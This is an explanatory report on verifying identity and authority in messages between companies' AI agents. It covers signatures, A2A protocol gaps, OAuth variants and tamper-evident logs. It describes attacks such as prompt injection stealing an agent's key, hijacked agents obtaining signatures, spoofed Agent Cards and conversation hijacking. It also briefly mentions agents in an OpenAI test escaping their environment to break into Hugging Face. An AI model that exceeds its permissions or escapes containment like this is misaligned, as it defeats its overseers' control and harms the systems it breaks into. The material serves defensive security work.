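A cascade in a supply chain would be harder to recognise than a market crash, because it would not show up in any public price. The alloy maker would see an unusually large order from a good customer, followed by a small one, and could easily blame the swing on a bad forecast.

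## What does a digital signature on a message prove?

A valid digital signature proves that someone with access to a particular secret key signed exactly this message. If the castings supplier also knows that the key belongs to the car-parts maker, it can rule out most impostors and any change to the message in transit. The signature doesn't show whether the car-parts maker needs 14,000 castings, or whether the agent that sent the figure was working properly.

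Many firms rely instead on TLS, the encryption behind secure websites. Backman, Richer and Sporny (2024), in *HTTP Message Signatures*, point out that TLS protects only one connection at a time. If the schedule change passes through a gateway, the gateway decrypts it and sends it on over a second connection, and could alter it in between. A signature stays with the message from the car-parts maker's software to the supplier's.

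### Signing the schedule change

Suppose the message is in JSON, a common text format for named fields. Two programs can write the same JSON data differently, for example with the fields in another order or the quantity as 14000.0 instead of 14000. A signature check depends on the exact characters, so it would fail if those characters changed. The firms therefore need a canonical form, a single agreed way of writing any given data.

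Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, also known as RFC 8785, define one. The software removes the spaces between fields, sorts the fields by name and writes each number in a fixed way. The main fields of the castings message become:

`{"new_quantity":14000,"old_quantity":10000,"part":"C-118","start":"2026-09-07"}`

The rules forbid two fields with the same name. Otherwise, a message could contain two new quantities, and the program that checks the signature might read one while the planning system reads the other. Very long numbers, such as a 17-digit order number, can lose digits in the conversion, so Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing them as text.

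The car-parts maker's software then computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the canonical text, and signs it with the secret key. In a toy version of RSA, a standard signature method, the fingerprint is the remainder when the quantity is divided by 33, which is 8 for 14,000. The secret key is 7 and the public key is 3.

signature = remainder of 8⁷ ÷ 33 = 2

check = remainder of 2³ ÷ 33 = 8

The supplier needs only the public key and the number 33 to recover 8 from the signature, which matches the fingerprint of 14,000. If somebody changes the quantity to 41,000, the fingerprint becomes 14 but the signature still gives 8, so the check fails.

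This toy example is easy to break. Anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the secret key, and a quantity of 14,033 has the same fingerprint as 14,000. Real RSA keys typically use a number with more than 600 digits, which nobody is known to be able to factor. Real hash functions make it impractical to find a second message with the same fingerprint.

A signature on these fields alone would still be valid if someone resent the message a week later or sent it to a different supplier. The car-parts maker therefore signs other details together with the fingerprint. RFC 9421, by Backman and colleagues, defines a standard way to do this for messages sent over the web.

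| Signed detail | Example | What it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver's address | The castings supplier's order system | Someone forwarding the order to another supplier |
| Fingerprint | Computed from the canonical text | A change from 14,000 to 41,000 |
| Creation and expiry times | 09:00 and 09:05 on 1 September | Reuse of an old copy |
| One-time number (nonce) | A long random value | A second copy within the five minutes |
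| Key identifier | "planning-2026" | Confusion over which public key to use |

### Checking the signature

The supplier's software can check the message in five steps:

1. It looks up the key identifier and rejects the message if it doesn't know the key or the key belongs to another partner.
2. It confirms that the signature covers all the details in the table.
3. It rebuilds the signed text from the message it received and verifies the signature with the public key.
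4. It computes the fingerprint of the message again and compares it with the signed one.
5. It checks the address and the times, and rejects the message if it has already seen the one-time number.

The fourth step is easy to miss. In RFC 9421, the signature covers the fingerprint, not the message itself. If the software skips the comparison, an attacker can replace 14,000 with 41,000, leave the old fingerprint in place and pass the signature check.

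The supplier has to remember each one-time number only until the message expires. With a five-minute limit, even a firm that received 5,500 orders a day would store only about 19 numbers at a time. But if the supplier's system is down for ten minutes, genuine orders expire and the customer has to sign them again.

One-time numbers don't catch every duplicate. If the car-parts maker's own system sends an order twice, it may sign the second copy with a new one-time number. The supplier then has to recognise the repeat by its order number, much as AS2 software does.

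An attacker could also remove the signature, since the message is still readable without it. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) makes this point about relays that pass messages between AI agents and model providers, and proposes that the receiver treat a missing signature as a failure. The castings supplier needs the same rule for every partner that has agreed to sign.

A system that has stopped checking signatures looks normal as long as every signature it receives is valid, so Backman and colleagues recommend testing with invalid ones too. They also warn that repeated failures may lead staff to turn the check off, and an attacker could cause such failures by damaging genuine messages.

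Signatures stop tampering between agents when the software enforces them. In the experiment in *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), one agent passed others a list of a task's requirements, which an attacker could alter in transit. When the list was unsigned, the checking software enforced a forged requirement.

### How the supplier knows whose key it is

Anyone can create a pair of keys and label it "car-parts maker". The supplier therefore needs separate evidence that the public key belongs to the firm, and each common method of getting it involves trusting a different party.

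| Method | What the key is tied to | Whom the supplier has to trust | How to revoke the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange in advance | A partner in the supplier's own records | The person and channel that delivered the key | The partner tells every firm that holds it |
| Certificate authority | A web domain or a company name | Every authority on the supplier's trust list | The authority publishes the revocation, and receivers look it up |
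| Workload identity (SPIFFE) | A running program | The partner's computing platform | The platform stops renewing a short-lived certificate |
| Decentralised identifier | An identifier its owner created | The system that stores the key's record | The owner replaces the key in the record |
| Legal-entity credential (vLEI) | A registered company, and people's roles in it | The scheme's operator, the issuer and the firm's own administrators | The issuer marks the credential as revoked |

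Exchanging keys in advance works well for a few established partners, but the exchange itself is the weak point. A fraudster can email "our new key" just as they might email new bank details, and the same call-back guards against both. The work also grows quickly, because 30 firms that all trade with each other need 435 exchanges.

A certificate authority takes over this work by checking each firm before signing its certificate, but the check may cover only control of a web domain. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar check in a registry of tools for AI agents, where publishers add a particular record to their domain's settings. This shows who controls the domain, but a fraudster can pass the same check for a lookalike domain.

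SPIFFE is a standard for giving identities to running programs. In Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026), the platform that runs an agent issues it a certificate, which the agent's software uses for signing. To check a signature, the castings supplier would have to obtain the platform's own public key from the car-parts maker. Red Hat also warns that an attacker who compromised the system that builds the software could slip an altered file into the genuine program, and the identity check would still pass.

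A decentralised identifier is a name that its owner creates without a central authority, together with a public record of the owner's key. In *AgentDID* (2026), the receiver looks up the identifier to get the public key, verifies the signature and checks a one-time number. An attacker without the secret key would have to forge a signature to impersonate the owner. But the identifier alone doesn't show which company owns it, so an unfamiliar company's agent also needs a credential from someone the receiver trusts.

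The vLEI (verifiable Legal Entity Identifier) addresses that problem. It builds on the LEI, a 20-character code that identifies a company in a global register. The foundation that oversees the register authorises issuers, which check the company and give it a digital credential. The company can then have credentials issued to people for their roles, such as purchasing director. These credentials tie a signature to the legal entity that the supplier would contract with or, in a dispute, sue.

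Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, argue that existing methods tie a key to too few facts about an agent. They propose an identity card for agents that separately covers the developer, the code, the operator and the place where the agent runs. Someone who took over the operator's systems couldn't pass off different code as the approved version. But the card would remain valid during a prompt injection, because planted text can change what an agent does without changing any of those four things. Zou and colleagues present a design and leave performance tests for later.

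Exchanging keys in advance is probably enough for the castings supplier and the car-parts maker, because they already have a contract and each other's phone numbers. The legal-entity credential would help more with new customers.

### Revoking a stolen key

A stolen key works until every receiver stops accepting it. Singh and colleagues list slow revocation among the critical bottlenecks for networks of agents. Short-lived certificates reduce the delay. If a thief copies a key at a random moment and nobody notices, the certificate remains valid for half its lifetime on average, which is six months for a one-year certificate and 30 minutes for a one-hour certificate. But short lifetimes don't help much if the thief can still use the car-parts maker's systems to get new certificates.

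The supplier also has to decide what to do with orders already signed with the key. It can't rely on the creation time in the signature, because the signer's own software sets it and a thief could enter a date before the theft. The supplier should keep its own record of when each order arrived, or get a timestamp from an independent service. It can then review the orders received between the theft and the revocation without questioning years of earlier ones.

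### Should the agent hold the key?

The simplest arrangement is to store the secret key where the car-parts maker's agent can read it, but prompt injection can then make the agent read the key and send it to an attacker. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), which covers agents that make hard-to-reverse payments, advises against ever keeping a long-lived key in an agent's memory or files.

The alternative to giving the agent the key is a separate signing service. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) proposes generating the key inside a secure device that returns signatures but never releases the key. The key can also be split between several devices that sign together without assembling it. In both designs, a hijacked agent can't reveal the key, but it can still request signatures.

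| Arrangement at the car-parts maker | What someone who hijacks the agent can do | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent holds the key | Copy the key and sign any message from anywhere | Every partner has to stop accepting the key |
| A service signs whatever the agent submits | Get any message signed while controlling the agent | The car-parts maker cuts off the agent's access |
| A service signs only messages that meet fixed rules | Get false messages signed if they meet the rules | The car-parts maker cuts off the agent's access |

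*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* outlines a design with fixed rules. The agent submits a proposed transaction, a separate program evaluates it and records a decision, and the signing service verifies that decision before signing. With a limit of 20%, such a service would reject the castings order for 14,000 but sign one for 12,000. The rules would also catch some honest mistakes.

The program that applies the rules has to receive the whole message. If the agent sends only a fingerprint, the program can't check whether the quantity is 10,000 or 14,000. Ideally, the service computes the fingerprint itself from the message that passed the rules.

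All three arrangements produce the same kind of signature, so the castings supplier can't tell from a signature which one the car-parts maker uses. The supplier could use the trading-partner agreement to require a separate signing service, but it would have to trust the car-parts maker or an auditor to confirm that the service exists.

### A valid signature on a false message

The signature is valid whether the message results from a hijacked agent, an honest mistake or a deliberate lie, because in each case it was made with the car-parts maker's key. *PCM* (2026), a proposal for attaching evidence to agents' messages, states that the sender "is the very party whose claims are in doubt".

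In an example from *Signed but Not Safe*, an agent extracted 139 requirements from its instructions, but 54 of them were preferences that it had wrongly marked as mandatory. A signature protects such a list, including its errors, from later changes.

How much signatures help depends on who sends the false messages. As an invented example, suppose that 50 of 10,000 messages in the car-parts maker's name are false. Impostors sent 20, a hijacked agent sent 5 and a mistaken agent sent 25. A perfect signature check removes the 20 from impostors, leaving 30 false messages among 9,980, so the rate falls from 0.5% to 0.3%. Signatures would help far more if impostors sent most of the false messages. But once impostors can't get through, attackers have more reason to hijack a real partner's agent.

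A successful signature check could even make an agent too trusting. In a test by Mao and colleagues, proof that labels were genuine seemed to have this effect. It is probably safer for an ordinary program to check the signature and reject messages that fail, without adding a remark such as "verified sender" to the text the model reads.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

In 2025, an attacker used valid credentials from Salesloft, a trusted supplier of sales software, to take data from its customers. Many of them had connected Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for company websites, to Salesforce, where they kept their own customer records. Drift logged in with OAuth tokens, codes that give a program access to an account without a password. Unlike a signature, an ordinary token isn't tied to a particular message, and anyone who copies it can use it.

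According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attacker had access to the company's account on GitHub, a site for storing code, between March and June 2025. They then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens for customers' connections. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attacker used these tokens against Salesforce customers from as early as 8 August until at least 18 August. Salesforce's core platform was accepting valid tokens, and the breach didn't come from a flaw in it. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth breach via Drift AI* (2025).

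Cloudflare (2025), an internet security company and one of the victims, published a timeline of the attack. The attacker logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on the evening of 12 August and spent parts of the next few days studying how the data was organised. On 17 August, the attacker exported the text of Cloudflare's customer support cases in just over three minutes. Salesloft revoked the connections on 20 August, and Cloudflare learned of the breach on 23 August. It found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all.

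Revocation was quick once it started, because Salesloft and Salesforce could cancel all of Drift's Salesforce tokens centrally. But for Cloudflare, this came three days after the theft. Customers who managed their own keys for other connections had to revoke each one themselves. Tokens that expired quickly might not have helped, since the attacker also stole refresh tokens, which a program uses to get new access tokens.

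The stolen tokens passed the login check, but the connections came from unusual internet addresses. Clari/Salesloft told its partners to treat even a successful login as suspect if it came from an address that Drift didn't normally use. Cloudflare recommends restricting in advance which addresses can connect. The castings supplier could do this for messages from the car-parts maker. That would stop many thieves who had copied the key, but not a hijacked agent, which sends from its usual address.

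Unlike a false castings order, the breach involved stealing data rather than placing orders, and the attacker took the tokens from the company's systems without having to hijack the chat agent's model. If every request had needed a signature from a key locked in a secure device, copied tokens would have been useless on their own. But an attacker inside Drift's cloud systems might still have been able to get signatures from the device.

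### Signatures as evidence

Signatures would still have stopped some costly frauds. If American Tooling Center had accepted new bank details only with its supplier's signature, the fraudster would have needed the supplier's key as well as a convincing email.

A digital signature also gives the recipient evidence to show others. If the car-parts maker later denies ordering 14,000 castings, the supplier can give the signed message to a court, which can repeat the check with the public key. This works only if the car-parts maker alone has the secret key. Some systems instead use a code made with a secret key that both firms share. The supplier can still detect messages from strangers, but it could have produced the code itself, so the code proves little to anyone else.

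The supplier can sign its acceptance too, and include the order's fingerprint in what it signs so that nobody can later attach the acceptance to a different quantity. Backman and colleagues warn against signing over only the order's signature, because an attacker may be able to craft a key that makes the same signature valid for another message.

A signed order can also change who pays for a mistake. If the trading-partner agreement makes the car-parts maker pay for any schedule signed with its key, the car-parts maker will normally have to pay for the surplus castings, even if someone hijacked its agent. It might object that a thief used the key, so the agreement should state who bears losses that occur before the car-parts maker reports a theft. The alloy maker has no such claim on the car-parts maker, because the order it received for extra metal carries only the castings supplier's signature.

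## What do agent protocols establish about a sender's identity and authority?

Agent protocols can establish which firm's system sent a request if the receiver requires a proper login. They establish much less about the sender's authority. The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol leaves each receiver to decide what a logged-in partner may do, and it has no standard way for the partner to show what its own firm has authorized it to do.

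A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026. Its specification marks requirements with MUST, recommendations with SHOULD and options with MAY. Several of the most useful safeguards are recommended or optional.

### One schedule change over A2A

Suppose the car-parts maker's agent uses A2A to raise its weekly order from 10,000 castings to 14,000. That agent is the client because it makes the request, and the castings supplier's agent is the server because it handles the request.

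The client starts by fetching the server's Agent Card, a file that lists the agent's name, skills, address and login requirements. A2A's specification requires every server to provide a card, which the client can usually find at a fixed address on the firm's web domain. The supplier may sign the card, and the client should check the signature before trusting the card. AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, describes signing and checking as separate options, so a signature offers no protection unless the supplier's developers have turned on signing and the client's developers have turned on checking.

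An attacker can copy the supplier's card and change only the address, so that orders go to the attacker. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) advises developers who have time for only one security task to check card signatures. But a valid signature doesn't show whether the client should trust the firm that owns the key.

The card also identifies only the supplier. The car-parts maker doesn't need a card to send a request, so the supplier has to rely on the login to learn who sent it.

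The client gets its login credential outside A2A, such as a certificate, an OAuth token or an API key (a long password for programs). The server must check every request against the login requirements on its Agent Card, but listing any is optional, as *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) points out. A supplier that lists none could arguably accept anonymous orders without breaking the rules. The paper's survey probed 36.1 million internet domains and collected only 310 Agent Cards, so few firms seem to publish one openly, although some may share theirs privately with partners.

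Next, the client sends its message, which can contain text, files or structured data. The message has no field for the sender's identity or a signature. If the supplier wants evidence it can later show a court, the two firms have to add a signature to the order themselves.

A2A gives every message from a client the role "user". A developer who copies that label into the language model's input would give a customer's request the same standing as one from the firm's own staff.

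The two agents may also understand a correct message differently, for example if the car-parts maker means 14,000 castings a month and the supplier's agent assumes 14,000 a week. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 18 agent protocols and found good support for delivering and formatting messages but little for clarifying or verifying what they mean. This is slightly harsh on A2A, which lets an agent pause a task and ask for more information but doesn't specify when it should.

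Finally, the supplier's agent either replies at once or opens a task, which can end as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The client can check on the task, keep a connection open for updates or give an address for notifications. The client can't see how the supplier's agent reached its result, because A2A is designed to keep each agent's workings private.

| Step | Required | Recommended | Optional |
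|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the card | Server provides a card | Client checks at least one signature | Server signs the card |
| Log in | Encrypted connection in live systems; server checks each request against its listed login requirements | Client checks the server's certificate | Server lists login requirements |
| Send the task | Server checks, under its own rules, that the client may make the request | Server limits message sizes and the number of requests | Server looks for duplicate messages |
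| Receive the result | Client checks the credentials on any notification | Client confirms that the notification is about a task it created | Server offers notifications |

### Eleven gaps that remain when everyone follows the rules

A firm could turn on every safeguard in the table and still be open to attack. In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) looked for attacks that work even when every party, including the attacker, obeys the specification, follows all the recommendations and uses every optional safeguard. Careless configuration therefore can't explain any of their findings.

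The researchers used language models to turn the specification into 929 formal statements, then into a map of an exchange's 37 states and the 76 moves between them. They searched the map for sequences of permitted moves that would break one of A2A's own security goals. Five searches produced 17 different candidates. An automated check rejected one, and the researchers reviewed the other 16 by hand. They confirmed 11, removed one duplicate and found that existing rules would prevent the remaining four.

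The map seems to have been essential. When Lotfi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the specification, it proposed nine attacks in two runs. All nine failed the same checks, mainly because the rules already prohibited them.

| Stage of the exchange | Confirmed gaps |
|---|---|
| Finding an agent | Nobody attests an agent's skills; the rules don't settle which keys to trust for card signatures |
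| Starting a task | One client can enter another client's conversation |
| Carrying out a task | Updates can continue after a client loses access; pieces of a result lack an integrity check; circumstances can change between a check and the action it allows; nobody verifies the address for notifications |
| Pausing a task | Permissions can grow as requests pass between agents; the original requester's identity gets lost; agents can wait for each other in a circle; a pause has no time limit |

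The researchers explain three of these gaps in detail.

**Conversations without an owner.** A2A groups related tasks under a conversation number, and an agent may use the conversation's history when it handles a new task. Suppose another customer of the castings supplier learns the car-parts maker's conversation number, logs in under its own name, and starts a new task with that number. The supplier's agent may then reveal the car-parts maker's plans in its answer. The other customer's text also joins the history, where it can influence how the agent handles the car-parts maker's next order. Lotfi and colleagues propose that the server record who created each conversation and reject everyone else unless the owner has agreed to share it.

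They argue that A2A's access rules cover tasks but not conversations, but the specification is less clear. It requires access checks on every request and applies them to "tasks and other resources", which a careful developer could reasonably take to include conversations. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, already ties an agent's memory of a conversation to the logged-in user's identity. Still, an explicit rule would be safer than relying on every developer to read the specification the same way.

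**Identity lost along a chain.** Each agent in A2A can identify only the agent that contacted it directly. Suppose the car-parts maker's agent passes the schedule change to a planning contractor's agent, which passes it to the castings supplier's agent. The supplier sees the contractor's login. If the supplier's agent then needs a password for the car-parts maker's design files, it pauses the task, and the request travels back along the chain. The person at the car-parts maker sees a request from their own agent and can't tell from the protocol who needs the password. If they send the password back the same way, the contractor's agent can keep a copy.

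A2A recommends sending such credentials directly to the agent that needs them. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this is hard to enforce when the protocol doesn't identify that agent. They would require a signed record of the original requester and every agent in the chain, along with credentials that only the intended agent can use.

An agent lists its own skills on its card, and no one else attests to them. A fraudulent foundry could claim that it makes safety-critical castings, receive a customer's confidential drawings and return invented test results. A signature on the card would prove only who published the claim. Under the proposed fix, an independent body would sign a statement about each skill, and clients would have to check that statement before handing over sensitive work. The statement wouldn't guarantee that the agent behaves well on a particular day, and catching some deceptive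 cards may require a separate check of their wording.

The researchers also built small formal models of these three gaps that a computer could check. In each model, the attack succeeded with A2A's existing protections and failed once they added the proposed fix. They reported the lost identities and ownerless conversations to A2A's maintainers, along with fixes. The protocol's Technical Steering Committee is working with them on changes to the specification.

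Lotfi and colleagues studied the specification rather than deployed systems, so their results don't show how many firms are exposed. In *A2ASecBench*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) provide a benchmark for testing whether systems that use A2A can withstand attacks. They divide the risks into supply-chain manipulation and weaknesses in the protocol's logic, and describe six attacks that cover every stage of an exchange. Two target the decision to admit an agent. In Agent Card spoofing, an attacker imitates another agent's card, and in capability cloaking, an agent hides or misstates what it can do.

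### A login doesn't authorise a 40% increase

Suppose the castings supplier closes all these gaps and knows that the request comes from the car-parts maker's agent. The agent logs in with an OAuth token whose scope, or list of permitted actions, includes changing schedules.

The supplier issued this token, so the scope records what the supplier allows the car-parts maker's agent to do, not what the car-parts maker itself allows. The rule that the purchasing director must approve any increase above 20% exists only in the car-parts maker's own systems. The agent can therefore log in, send 14,000 and pass every check, although nobody asked the director.

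A narrower scope wouldn't necessarily help with this. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from an open-source project for agent identity software, explains that an A2A request has no standard field for the requested action, so the receiving agent has to infer the action from the message. The castings supplier could enforce a limit with an ordinary program if both firms agreed on a structured field for the quantity, but they would have to arrange this outside A2A.

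To get a token, someone normally has to register each agent with each partner and manage a shared secret. A firm with three agents and 40 suppliers would need 120 registrations. A draft internet standard would instead let an agent use a web address as its name and publish its public keys there. This would make it easier to prove who the agent is, but it wouldn't give the supplier the purchasing director's rule.

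### Recording on whose behalf an agent acts

OAuth token exchange is a standard way to replace one token with another that records a delegation. For the castings order, it could work as follows:

1. The purchasing director logs in to the car-parts maker's identity system and receives a token in her name.
2. The planning agent sends her token to the identity system, together with a token of its own.
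3. The identity system issues a new token that names her as the person represented and the agent as the one acting for her.
4. If the contractor's agent takes over, another exchange names it as the current actor and moves the planning agent to a list of earlier actors.

The supplier can now see the purchasing director's name behind the contractor's request, but it has to trust that the car-parts maker's identity system recorded the delegation correctly. Under the token exchange standard, earlier actors are also only background information. The supplier should decide whether to allow a request based only on the person represented and the current actor, so an untrustworthy agent earlier in the chain may not count against the request.

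A proposal posted by the IETF (2026) argues that token exchange works for a single handover but doesn't solve the problem of trust across a chain of agents. Liu and Ni (2025) propose a way to carry an A2A chain inside a token, but only within "trusted domains", so two companies would have to agree to treat each other's systems as trusted before using it.

Even a complete delegation chain doesn't show that the purchasing director approved 14,000 castings. Her name in the token shows only that the agent acts for her, and she may have given it general access that morning without discussing castings at all.

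### Tying a token to one holder

Anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it, as the Salesloft Drift attacker did. A holder-bound token prevents this by also requiring its user to have a secret key.

DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) is a standard method for tying a token to a key that its holder must have. The car-parts maker's software creates a key pair, and the login server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With each request, the software signs a short proof that includes the web address, the time and a one-time number. The supplier checks that the proof matches the fingerprint in the token, so a thief who has only the token can't produce a valid proof. Firms can get similar protection by tying the token to the certificate the software uses for its encrypted connection.

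The DPoP proof doesn't cover the contents of the message. If a faulty gateway changes 10,400 to 14,000 in an order, the proof remains valid, so the firms still need a signature on the order to detect the change. A holder-bound token also doesn't stop an attacker who hijacks the agent, because the agent's software will produce proofs for the attacker's requests.

### Permissions that can only narrow

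A delegation record and a holder-bound token can both omit the 20% rule. A macaroon, a type of token that Google researchers introduced in 2014, can carry such a rule because anyone who holds it can add restrictions but can't remove them.

The supplier starts with a secret key *K* and a function called a message authentication code (MAC), which combines a key and a text into a short code. Nobody can practically work backwards from the code to the key. The supplier computes the first code and gives it to the car-parts maker, which adds two restrictions of its own:

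code₁ = MAC(*K*, "the car-parts maker may change schedules")

code₂ = MAC(code₁, "only part C-118")

code₃ = MAC(code₂, "no more than 12,000 a week")

The car-parts maker gives its agent the three statements and code₃, but not the earlier codes. The agent can add a further restriction by using code₃ as the next key. To remove the limit of 12,000, it would need code₂, which it can't work out from code₃.

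When an order arrives, the supplier uses *K* to recompute the codes in turn and compares the last one with the code it received. An ordinary program then applies each restriction, so it rejects an order for 14,000 regardless of any remark about the plant manager. The limit is a fixed number rather than a percentage so that the agent can't get past it in several small steps.

This is the first of these remedies to give the supplier the car-parts maker's own rule, but it has practical drawbacks. The supplier's program has to be able to interpret every restriction and reject any token containing one it doesn't recognise. When demand really rises above 12,000, someone authorised to issue a new token has to do so.

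Checking a macaroon also requires *K*, so normally only the issuer can do it. Biscuit, a newer design, uses public-key signatures instead. The car-parts maker could issue its own Biscuit tokens, and any supplier that knew its public key could check them and the restrictions added later.

A restriction still can't show that an order within the limit is right. If the car-parts maker needs 10,000 castings and its agent orders 11,900 by mistake, the order passes.

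### Asking a person to approve one task

Because firms won't want to set every limit in advance, A2A lets an agent pause a task to request authorisation. The castings supplier's agent could pause when it receives the figure of 14,000 and ask the car-parts maker's agent to obtain approval. If the maker's agent is working for another agent, it can pause its own task and pass the request on until it reaches the purchasing director.

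The pause does not itself grant permission. A2A's working draft explicitly leaves open what an approval covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. As Ghumare points out, an agent can't assume that one approval covers later messages about the same task. An agent shouldn't treat the purchasing director's approval of 14,000 as permission to order 18,000 the next day.

AGNTCY sketches a token that would fill this gap. Applied to the castings order, it could contain:

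| Part of the token | Example |
|---|---|
| Person represented | The purchasing director |
| Agents acting for her | The planning agent, then the contractor's agent |
| Holder | A fingerprint of the contractor's agent's key |
| Task | The number of this A2A task |
| Permitted action | Raise part C-118 to 14,000 a week |
| Expiry | One hour after approval |

The purchasing director would see both the original goal and the specific action she had to approve. The token could enforce only the action, because no program can reliably check whether an order for 14,000 serves a goal such as "keep both production lines supplied".

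AGNTCY also proposes that the client declare in advance which action it wants, so that the server can refuse anything beyond it. The server must use the declaration only to narrow the permissions the client already has. Otherwise, an agent could gain a permission by claiming to have it.

This approach brings in a person who may know whether the plant needs 14,000 castings, so it can sometimes catch a false claim as well as a missing permission. But if she relies on a summary from the agent that made the mistake, she'll probably approve the wrong number.

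AGNTCY argues for task-specific permissions by citing an OpenAI security test in which agents with a legitimate goal broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The example only partly supports the argument, because the agents escaped their test environment through an unknown software flaw, and a token with narrower permissions can't stop an agent that bypasses the permission check. Such a token could still limit what the agent can do with the access it already has.

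### Signed payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, uses three kinds of mandate, which are signed records of what a buyer has allowed an agent to buy. An intent mandate sets conditions, such as a maximum price, for a purchase the agent may make while the buyer is away. A cart mandate records the buyer's approval of particular goods at a particular price. A payment mandate shows the bank and the card network that an agent took part.

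Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, links the permissions for an agent's purchase in a chain of signatures. The bank that issued the card vouches for the buyer's key. The buyer signs the limits and names the agent's key, and the agent signs the final purchase. A seller or card network can verify the three signatures and use the signed records to check whether the agent exceeded the buyer's limits.

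These payment designs mainly serve shoppers, but the car-parts maker could use the same structure for orders. Its purchasing director would sign a mandate that lets the planning agent order up to 14,000 of part C-118 a week until December, and the agent would attach the mandate to each schedule change. The supplier could then check each change against the limit without contacting her.

Ghumare notes that Google Cloud and PayPal's work on payment authorisation runs alongside A2A and isn't part of it. A firm that supports A2A therefore doesn't automatically support mandates.

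### What firms use today

Companies regularly use only some of these remedies with each other. This matters most for establishing a sender's authority, because the well-established tools mainly record the receiver's permissions.

| Method | What it can establish | Current use |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary OAuth token | Which program has access, and what the receiver allows it to do | Common between firms, including for Drift's connections to Salesforce |
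| Token exchange | On whose behalf a program acts | Mostly inside one organisation |
| Holder-bound token | That the user of the token also has a particular key | Between financial firms, for example in Brazil's and Australia's open banking schemes |
| Macaroon or Biscuit | Which restrictions holders have added | Mostly services that issue and check their own tokens, such as the Python software store PyPI |
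| Token for one A2A task | That somebody approved one action | Proposed; AGNTCY doesn't issue these tokens yet |
| Payment mandate | What a buyer has allowed an agent to buy | Designed mainly for consumer purchases |

AGNTCY's software can already check an agent's identity, limit which tools it may use and ask a person to approve a sensitive action. In its worked example of an agent that repairs an online service, current tools support five of the nine steps. The missing parts are a standard way to declare an action, a link between a person's approval and A2A's pause, and the token for a single task.

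There is little public evidence that firms use macaroons, Biscuit or payment mandates for orders between their agents. For now, the castings supplier could get much of the same protection by asking the car-parts maker for a signed list of limits and entering them into its own order system. The limits would be slow to update, but two established partners could set them up without waiting for a new standard.

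### Should A2A do more?

By design, A2A itself does little to establish a sender's identity and authority. The protocol treats agents as ordinary business applications that rely on existing web security. A 2025 guide to A2A's features for large firms explains that this lets companies use the identity systems, monitoring and expertise they already have. A July draft posted by the IETF (2026) similarly applies OAuth and other existing standards to agents instead of inventing new protocols.

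Agent protocols have good reason to use an existing login system such as OAuth, which researchers have examined for years. In *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0* (2016), Fett, Küsters and Schmitz found four attacks, proposed fixes and proved that the fixed version was secure in a detailed model of the web. A new login system for agents would start without that scrutiny. Firms also divide authority differently, so no protocol could sensibly set the same limit for all of them.

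Contracts can settle some of what remains. In nearly every US state, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act recognises contracts that two programs make with each other, even if no person reviewed them. The trading-partner agreement could make the car-parts maker pay for any increase of up to 20% that its agent sends, and require the purchasing director's signature for larger increases. The supplier would then know which orders it can safely act on, without knowing how the car-parts maker organises its approvals.

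However, Lotfi and colleagues argue that the protocol should define how identity passes along a chain, because the protection works only if every agent in the chain supports it. They are probably right. The castings supplier and the car-parts maker can agree on a private format, but a supplier with 40 customers can't easily support 40 formats, and it may have no contract with an agent further back in the chain. A shared format for delegation records and limits would still let each firm set its own limits.

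## How can a receiver check the claims inside a message?

The castings supplier can check the remark "the plant manager approved this" by asking the car-parts maker's agent to attach evidence, or by looking for evidence that the agent had no part in producing. Attached evidence works best for events that somebody recorded when they happened, such as an approval. The demand figure of 14,000 is a forecast, so no record of a past event can show that it is right, and the supplier has to compare it with other data.

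### One approval in a log of four entries

The car-parts maker's agent could attach a copy of the approval, but someone may have edited the copy. An append-only log makes such edits detectable. Its operator can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without leaving evidence. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies logs of this kind for the certificates that websites use.

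Suppose the car-parts maker's log has four entries, each with a fingerprint:

| Entry | Fingerprint |
|---|---|
| 1. The planning agent asks to raise part C-118 to 14,000 a week | 12 |
| 2. The approval system asks the plant manager | 45 |
| 3. The plant manager approves 14,000 | 7 |
| 4. The planning agent prepares the schedule change | 30 |

The log combines neighbouring fingerprints in pairs until only one, the root, is left. In a toy version, combining *x* and *y* gives the remainder when 3*x* + 5*y* is divided by 97.

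entries 1 and 2: remainder of (3 × 12 + 5 × 45) ÷ 97 = 67

entries 3 and 4: remainder of (3 × 7 + 5 × 30) ÷ 97 = 74

root: remainder of (3 × 67 + 5 × 74) ÷ 97 = 86

The operator signs the root, 86. To prove that the approval is in the log, the agent sends entry 3 and two numbers, 30 and 67, to the supplier. The supplier computes the fingerprint 7 from the entry, combines it with 30 to get 74, combines 67 with 74 to get 86, and compares the result with the signed root. If somebody had changed the approved quantity and the fingerprint had become 8, the supplier would get 4 instead of 86 and the check would fail.

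This is an inclusion proof. The supplier doesn't need to see the other three entries, and the proof stays short as the log grows, because each step covers twice as many entries. A proof for a log with a million entries needs only 20 fingerprints. A similar calculation, called a consistency proof, shows that a newer version of the log still contains all the old entries in the same order.

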